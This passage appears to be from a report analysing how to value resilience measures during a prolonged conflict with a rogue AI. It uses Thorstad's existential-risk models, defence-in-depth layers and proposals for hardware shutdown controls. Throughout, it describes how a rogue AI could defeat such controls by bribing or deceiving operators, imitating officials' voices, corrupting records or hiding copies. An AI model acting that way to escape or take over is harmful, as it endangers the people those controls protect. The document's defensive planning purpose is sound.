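Eradicating one rogue AI does not protect people from pandemics, wars or the next rogue AI. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues that continuing risk greatly reduces the value of surviving any single danger. He is responding to people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, and he thinks the first claim usually undermines the second.

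His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value and the same chance x of extinction. Humanity then survives (1 − x)/x more centuries on average, which is four centuries if x is 20 percent and 999 if x is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people could eliminate this century's risk but do nothing about the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20 percent per century, they have a 20 percent chance of saving a future worth five centuries, including the present one, so the expected gain is one century. If the risk is 1 percent per century, they have a 1 percent chance of saving 100 centuries, and the expected gain is again one century. A higher risk makes their action more likely to prevent a loss but reduces the value of the future they would save, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

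An unending conflict with a constant loss rate has the same structure, with years in place of centuries. At a loss rate of 2 percent a year and no chance of eradication, humanity can expect 49 more years. Removing the danger for one year would add exactly one year on average. But if people can also eradicate the AI, at a rate of 3 percent a year, one year without danger would reduce the chance of eventual loss from 40 to 38.8 percent. If eradication led to a future of 1,000 centuries, that reduction would add about 12 centuries on average.

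The value of surviving therefore depends mainly on how safe people would be afterwards. Thorstad considers the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. He starts with a 20 percent risk per century and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth 16 centuries if the high risk lasts two centuries before falling to 0.1 percent per century, but only 0.4 of a century if the high risk lasts 20 centuries.

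He compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to make the remaining time pleasant.

A conflict lasting 20 years is short by this standard, but it may not be the last one. If a new rogue AI always appeared sooner or later, with the same 40 percent chance of loss each time, humanity would win an average of 1.5 conflicts before losing one. The later risk would depend on how people eradicated the first AI. It might be low if they used trustworthy AI systems that could also stop the next one. If they destroyed computers instead, somebody could eventually rebuild them and repeat the mistake.

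*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies a similar argument to a published estimate of the value of biosecurity. The estimate assumed that humanity would survive for a million years unless a biological catastrophe killed everyone, and one version put the price of an additional year of human life at $18 to $50. When Thorstad included the other existential risks, the price rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the total risk was 20 percent per century, but stayed at $18 to $50 if it was 1 percent. Someone valuing the eradication of a rogue AI could make the same error by assuming that nothing else would threaten the survivors.

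He also warns against confusing the risk in one period with the risk over many. A risk of 1 percent per century becomes about 63 percent over 100 centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years would require a risk below about two in a million per century. People alive now can affect the risk in their own century but probably have little control over it a million years from now.

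### Replies to Thorstad's argument

One reply is that risk may fall fast enough to leave a lasting chance of survival, as in the bottom row of the table of loss rates. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2020 using a model of economic growth. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. Under a range of assumptions, the best allocation of resources reduces existential risk towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

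*High risk, low reward* treats Aschenbrenner's model as one of the best arguments for a time of perils but raises three doubts about it. The model assumes that consumption creates the risk, whereas the greatest dangers seem to come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And each country would prefer others to pay for protection. These doubts also apply to a rogue AI. An AI built to hunt it might escape control, and each government could leave the expensive search for copies to others.

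Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for a single paper. This omission matters a great deal when applying his argument to a conflict with a rogue AI. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog focuses on this possibility and argues that there is a non-trivial chance that very advanced AI would almost eliminate the risk of extinction.

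The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects more generally that even a small chance of a very long future can dominate the calculation. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that humanity will face a 20 percent risk every century after eradication, and sees a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 percent. The future is worth 4 centuries in the first case and 9,999 in the second. Weighted by these probabilities, the average is about 104 centuries, and about 96 percent of it comes from the case with a 1 percent chance.

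Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that 1 percent may be far too high a probability for a long, safe future. The hypothesis requires risk to be high now, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for a million years or more. He argues that most claims this specific about the distant future deserve tiny probabilities unless there is strong evidence for them. If the chance of a long, safe future were one in a million, it would add only one year to the average.

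Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that his figures illustrated how expected value works, and that the carol scenario is far less credible than a time of perils. He seems to be right on the second point, because most people want to survive and would try to reduce the risk, while hardly anybody would try to bring about endless carols. A probability of one in a million for a lasting drop in risk therefore looks overconfident. But people who want to be safe may still be unable to stay safe for a million years, so 1 percent is not an obviously cautious figure either.

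The dispute matters less for people deciding whether to prevent an attack. If permanent loss means extinction, the 2 percent chance of immediate loss alone amounts to an expected 160 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive. *High risk, low reward* allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost even if only the benefits to living people are counted. A 2023 Vanderbilt University article, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, quotes Thorstad as saying that we "cannot entirely diminish the importance of taking existential threats seriously". His argument has more force for a generation already fighting a rogue AI, which has to decide how much of its own welfare to give up for people in the distant future.

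## Valuing resilience work during a continuing conflict

People living through a long conflict with a rogue AI can work on ending it and on keeping society going in the meantime. Storing food and training engineers to run a power station by hand mostly help to keep society going. Whether they also lower the risk of permanent loss depends on how they affect the loss rate and the eradication rate, and some measures could lower both rates.

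### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all. Response makes it less likely to grow into a global catastrophe, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction. The probability of extinction from a given danger is then

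**p = c · g · e**

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it becomes global if it happens, and e is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global.

The earlier example of a 10 percent chance of a major AI attack fits this formula fairly well, with permanent loss in place of extinction. The chance of an attack, c, is 10 percent. People eradicate the AI straight away in three attacks out of ten, so response fails in the other seven and g is 70 percent. The chance of an attack where response fails is therefore 7 percent. Of those 7 percentage points, 4 eventually end in permanent loss, so e is about 57 percent. Multiplying c, g and e gives the total risk of 4 percent.

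Halving any one factor halves the total, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor people can halve most often. Comparing percentage points would be misleading, because taking five points off c would halve the 4 percent risk, while taking five points off g would only lower it to about 3.7 percent.

A layer that is almost certain to fail may not be worth funding. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all of them, because the best options in each run out as spending grows. A small budget might do more good if spent on a single layer.

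### An enemy that can attack again

The formula still holds when the layers affect one another, because g and e are conditional probabilities. But changing one factor may then change the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their analysis, although they mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

A rogue AI would make these interactions much stronger because, unlike an asteroid, it could look for shelters. The paper classes an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals as an "agency risk", in which an agent deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate their survival plans.

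A surviving AI could also strike again before people had rebuilt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. Suppose a country stores 12 months of food, each attack uses up six months' worth, and the country can replace four months' worth a year. The reserves would easily cover a single attack, but if attacks came every year, the fifth would leave people two months short.

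The layers also share staff and equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventive control and recovery. In an ongoing conflict, engineers might have to repair the damage from one attack while searching for surviving copies of the AI and trying to prevent the next attack. If a country assigned nearly all its engineers to repairs, its people would live more comfortably, but its eradication rate would probably fall.

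### Keeping containment possible and survivable

Gruetzemacher divides resilience work into two kinds. The first keeps a "ceiling" on the incident, so that people can still contain the AI and regain control however capable it becomes. The second keeps the "floor" of harm from people's own countermeasures survivable.

To keep containment possible, he would have experts list every way an incident could become irreversible and then close them off, starting with the easiest. For example, robots might stop working unless equipment under human control regularly sent them a cryptographic authorization. The robots' hardware would check for it, so software could not override the requirement. Large power stations would keep a physical shutdown mechanism that nobody could bypass over a network, and restarting them would take two people on site. Governments could also monitor equipment used to engineer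 pathogens.

Gruetzemacher says that these examples need much more technical detail, and he doesn't know which organization could manage such a large project. He also makes the generous assumption, for the sake of the examples, that systems that are secure today would withstand a superintelligence. He insists that governments should design the defences to withstand an adversarial AI, because defences built for human attackers may not be strong enough.

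Making containment survivable looks more like ordinary disaster planning on a national scale. His priorities are food, power and medicines, and he notes that cold countries could be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this planning, but he says the public can't tell whether its plans would be adequate for a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

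The two kinds of work affect different parts of the 10 percent example. If people can contain an AI that would otherwise have won at once, an immediate permanent loss becomes a conflict, which they might still lose. If they can survive containment, they can keep the networks off long enough to find more copies of the AI, which may raise the eradication rate. They might also get used to living without networks.

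### Willingness to act and deterrence

Resilience might also affect whether officials order a shutdown in time. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to order one if they know society would survive it. Suppose a shutdown would certainly prevent an attack that would kill 100 million people, but would itself kill 20 million. A government that counted only deaths would order the shutdown if it thought the attack was more than 20 percent likely. If food reserves and backup power cut the shutdown's death toll to 2 million, that threshold would fall to 2 percent.

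It would also act on more false alarms. If it responded to 20 warnings that each had a 5 percent chance of being real, it could expect the shutdowns to kill 40 million people and prevent one attack that would have killed 100 million. The shutdowns would save more lives than they took in expectation, but the public would probably stop cooperating long before the twentieth one.

Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter some AI systems from attacking. An AI planning a takeover would be less sure of success if people could sustain a long shutdown, and their threat to cut the power would hardly be credible if everyone knew it would starve the population. He supports both claims with reasoning rather than data or experiments.

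The claim about officials is the more plausible of the two, because it only requires people to be more willing to take actions that harm them less. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's exercise asked for manual backups, but this is weak evidence that having the backups would have changed their decisions.

The closest parallel to the claim about deterrence concerns relations between states. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict with rival powers, and draws on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Unlike rival powers, a rogue AI may have no cities or populations to lose. To be deterred, it would have to care about surviving or achieving its goals later, and believe that waiting served it better than attacking.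 Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might take large risks.

Preparations for a shutdown could provoke an attack. In Fearon's bargaining model, a side that would suffer less from a war is more willing to fight one. If a government rapidly stockpiled supplies during a standoff, an AI might conclude that a shutdown was coming and strike first. Reserves that had existed for decades would be much less alarming, which is a reason to build them before they seem necessary.

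### Recalculating the 4 percent risk

In the original example, the 4 percent risk consists of 2 percentage points from immediate loss and 2 from conflicts that people eventually lose. The table shows how this risk would change if resilience work altered the rates or the immediate losses. The inputs are again illustrative guesses.

| Change | Share of conflicts lost | Total risk of permanent loss | Average length of a conflict |
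|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4.0% | 20 years |
| Loss rate falls from 2% to 1% a year | 25% | 3.25% | 25 years |
| Eradication rate rises from 3% to 6% a year | 25% | 3.25% | 12.5 years |
| Both original rates halve | 40% | 4.0% | 40 years |
| Half of the immediate losses become conflicts | 40% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| Half of the immediate losses become conflicts, and the loss rate falls to 1% | 25% | 2.5% | 25 years |

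Halving the loss rate lowers the overall chance of permanent loss by 0.75 percentage points, because the chance of a conflict is 5 percent and people lose 25 percent of conflicts instead of 40. Doubling the eradication rate lowers it by the same amount, but the average conflict is half as long as with the lower loss rate. If a conflict killed a million people a year, it would kill 12.5 million on average with the higher eradication rate and 25 million with the lower loss rate.

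If both rates halve, the odds of losing stay the same and the average conflict lasts twice as long. This could happen if the protections that made it harder for the AI to win also made its copies harder to remove. A measure that halves the loss rate improves the odds only if the eradication rate stays above 1.5 percent. If the eradication rate fell to 1 percent, people would eventually lose half of the conflicts, more than if they had done nothing.

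Delay can still be valuable because a breakthrough might come in the extra time. In conflicts that end in loss, the loss would come after an average of 40 years instead of 20. Suppose that 20 years after the conflict starts, researchers discover a guaranteed way to eradicate the AI. By then, about 25 percent of conflicts would already have ended in loss at the original rates, compared with about 16 percent at the halved rates.

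Delay can also raise the chance of permanent loss if the conflict exposes people to other dangers. In the earlier example, an emergency government had a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent dictatorship, which brought the total chance of permanent loss in a conflict to about 45 percent. If the other two rates halve and the dictatorship rate stays the same, the total rises to 50 percent, because a dictatorship has more time to develop.

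The calculation is different for attacks that would otherwise end in immediate loss. If resilience work turns half of these into ongoing conflicts, immediate loss falls by 1 percentage point. People eventually lose 40 percent of those conflicts, so total loss falls by only 0.6 points. An analyst who counted ongoing conflict as recovery would put the reduction at 1 point and overstate the work's value by two thirds.

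Some measures are worth more together. Halving the loss rate saves 0.75 points and preventing half of the immediate losses saves 0.6, a total of 1.35. Doing both saves 1.5, because people then have a better chance of winning the conflicts that replace immediate losses. A funder who judged the two projects separately would slightly undervalue them.

### Five measures under repeated attack

Someone assessing a resilience measure could ask whether it would still work after several attacks, whether the AI could capture it, and whether it would shorten the conflict or only prolong it. Nobody has tested any measure against a rogue AI, so the answers have to come from reasoning about how each measure works.

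A rogue AI would gain much less from capturing a grain store than from capturing a data centre, because it does not need food, though it might trade the food for people's cooperation. It could also burn or poison the grain, or falsify the records of what was there. Many small stores with paper records would therefore be safer than a few large ones. Food reserves give people more time, but they help to end the conflict only if people use that time to find and remove copies of the AI. Even so, Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after global catastrophes.

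Manual operation of power and water should hold up well under repeated attack, since no AI can hack a valve that only turns by hand. The staff are more vulnerable, because an AI could bribe, deceive or kill them, and they would lose their skills without practice. An attacker could also use a shutdown switch by persuading the operators to press it, so stopping a station, and not only restarting it, might need safeguards. With those in place, manual control would probably shorten the conflict, because operators could cut the power to a suspect data centre while keeping a hospital running.

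Spreading power generation over many small sites is harder to judge. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which parts of the world are most resilient to global catastrophes, lists decentralization among the most common advantages because it avoids a single point of failure. In a conflict with an AI, thousands of solar panels and small generators could keep clinics open, but they could also power hidden copies of the AI, and nobody could switch off all of these power sources at once.

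Separate communication systems may do the most to shorten a conflict, because search teams in different countries would need to coordinate while the internet was down. An AI could repeatedly jam a radio network, but people would notice. Imitating a minister's voice to order the teams to stand down would be more dangerous. Teams could guard against this with codes exchanged in person, but they would need new ones throughout the conflict. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing plans for a power cut on computers, and plans for fighting an AI should likewise be kept where it cannot read or alter them.

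Replacement hardware is the riskiest of the five. It could end a conflict if people removed every old machine before connecting the new ones. If they missed a copy of the AI, it might spread to the new machines. The AI would then have better computers, and the stock would be used up. The AI might also raid the warehouse. The danger depends on what people store. A spare electrical transformer can't run an AI, and a simple water pump controller could run only a very small one, if any. It seems sensible to stockpile transformers and simple controllers first, and to keep powerful processors in reserve until the search is over.

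### Recovery research and a danger that has passed

Research on recovery from disasters mostly assumes that the danger has passed. The best-known cases are encouraging. A Happier World, a video series that summarizes a chapter of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, describes Hiroshima after the atomic bombing of 1945. About 140,000 people died, yet within days a nearby bank had reopened and some trains and water pumps were working. The city's population recovered within a decade. But Hiroshima rebuilt without further attack, since Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing.

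The video also considers a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity. About 80 million people would survive, along with many tools and most of the world's knowledge. The video concludes that the survivors would probably rebuild, though this could take centuries. A rogue AI would change the assumptions behind that conclusion, because it could destroy the machines the survivors needed, or wait for them to get the machines working and then take them over.

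Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), summarized his argument in a comment on the video. He thinks that a collapse leading to extinction and one that people could never recover from are both unlikely, but that nobody can rule them out. He considers it more important which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. This concern also applies to an ongoing conflict, perhaps more urgently, since emergency governments might shape those systems for decades before any recovery began. Gruetzemacher similarly considers a recovery inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power.

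*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* is more relevant to repeated attacks because it considers natural shocks in the decades after a collapse. It finds that these shocks would probably reduce the number of survivors further but would be fairly unlikely to kill them all. Its main uncertainties are whether it underestimates the shocks and whether surviving groups might avoid one another for fear of disease. An AI could add to the shocks by attacking survivors, and it could discourage contact between groups by spreading false reports of an epidemic.

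*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models collapse and recovery using a recovery fraction and a recovery delay before rebuilding. The fraction is higher when more knowledge, technology and resources survive. Preparation can improve both. For example, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault holds more than a million seed samples, and "recovery kits" could preserve essential knowledge. The vault and kits would also be useful in a conflict with an AI, but the AI could insert errors into a digital kit, so a printed one would be safer.

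Even very good recovery may not restore a society if the attacks continue. Suppose each attack destroys half of a society's productive capacity, and people make up half of the shortfall before the next one. After a single attack, they would get steadily closer to full capacity. Under repeated attack, capacity would settle into a cycle between about one third and two thirds of its original level. If they made up three quarters of the shortfall each time, the cycle would run between about 43 and 86 percent. Faster recovery helps, but capacity would never return to its original level while the attacks continued.

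Resilient-food research has a similar limitation. It usually covers how to feed people after something has killed the crops or blocked the sun, and a hazard such as volcanic dust does not return in response to people's recovery. *No Place to Hide?* covers large cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses as well as eruptions. It finds that no place is resilient against every danger, and that even Australia, which does best across the widest range, would need international trade and cooperation. It also finds trade-offs between withstanding a disaster's immediate impact and coping with its long-term consequences, and people under repeated attack would have to do both at once.

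### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

The strongest doubt about resilience work is that it would be futile against a superintelligence. If the AI can overcome any defence, food stores only delay defeat, and by the reasoning of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the money should go to a layer of defence that might work.

This would be decisive if people knew they would face a superintelligence, but they are more likely to be unsure. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that resilience work would achieve nothing and a 20 percent chance that it would halve the loss rate, as in the table. On average, it would then reduce the chance of permanent loss by 0.15 percentage points. If permanent loss means extinction, that would avert 12 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, which would justify a good deal of spending. Physical limits might also constrain a superintelligence,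 and a weaker AI might attack first. However, these arguments support only measures with some chance of working, which may not include every project described as resilience work.

Others may worry that resilience takes money from prevention. Prevention has a large advantage because it avoids the deaths in the conflict as well as the permanent losses. In the example, the total risk is 40 percent of the chance of an attack, so halving the loss rate lowers the total risk as much as cutting that chance from 10 to about 8.1 percent. If the same money could cut the chance of an attack by more than that, people should spend it on prevention.

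Gruetzemacher replies that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development and more certain than solving alignment. There is some evidence that prevention through law would be difficult. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts assessed 11 categories of measures in early 2025. They had limited optimism about most of them and became more sceptical over three rounds. But this does not show that resilience would be easier, because national food reserves and redesigned power stations would also need laws and public money. Gruetzemacher himself says that no state has acted on the research about feeding people after a catastrophe.

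Resilience work also helps in other disasters. Food stores and manual controls would be useful in a pandemic or a solar storm even if no AI ever went rogue. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, argues that a civilization that deals well with lesser catastrophes would be better placed to face the greatest ones, because it would have more resources and better coordination.

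Resilience could also lead developers to take more risks because society seems safer, which might raise the chance of an attack. Halving the loss rate reduces the share of attacks that eventually end in permanent loss from 40 to 32.5 percent, but this improvement would disappear if the chance of an attack rose from 10 to about 12.3 percent. Nobody knows whether developers would react this way, but the possibility is a good reason to judge them by the safety of their systems and give them no credit for the country's food reserves.

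Once a conflict has started, resilience work competes mainly with the search for surviving copies rather than with prevention. It is too late to prevent the first attack, although people still need to stop the AI's next attack and keep other rogue AIs from appearing. At the original rates, doubling the eradication rate improves the odds of recovery as much as halving the loss rate, so if both cost the same, the search is the better use of money because it also shortens the war. A government might still have to pay for food and power first, since search teams cannot work for long in a starving country.
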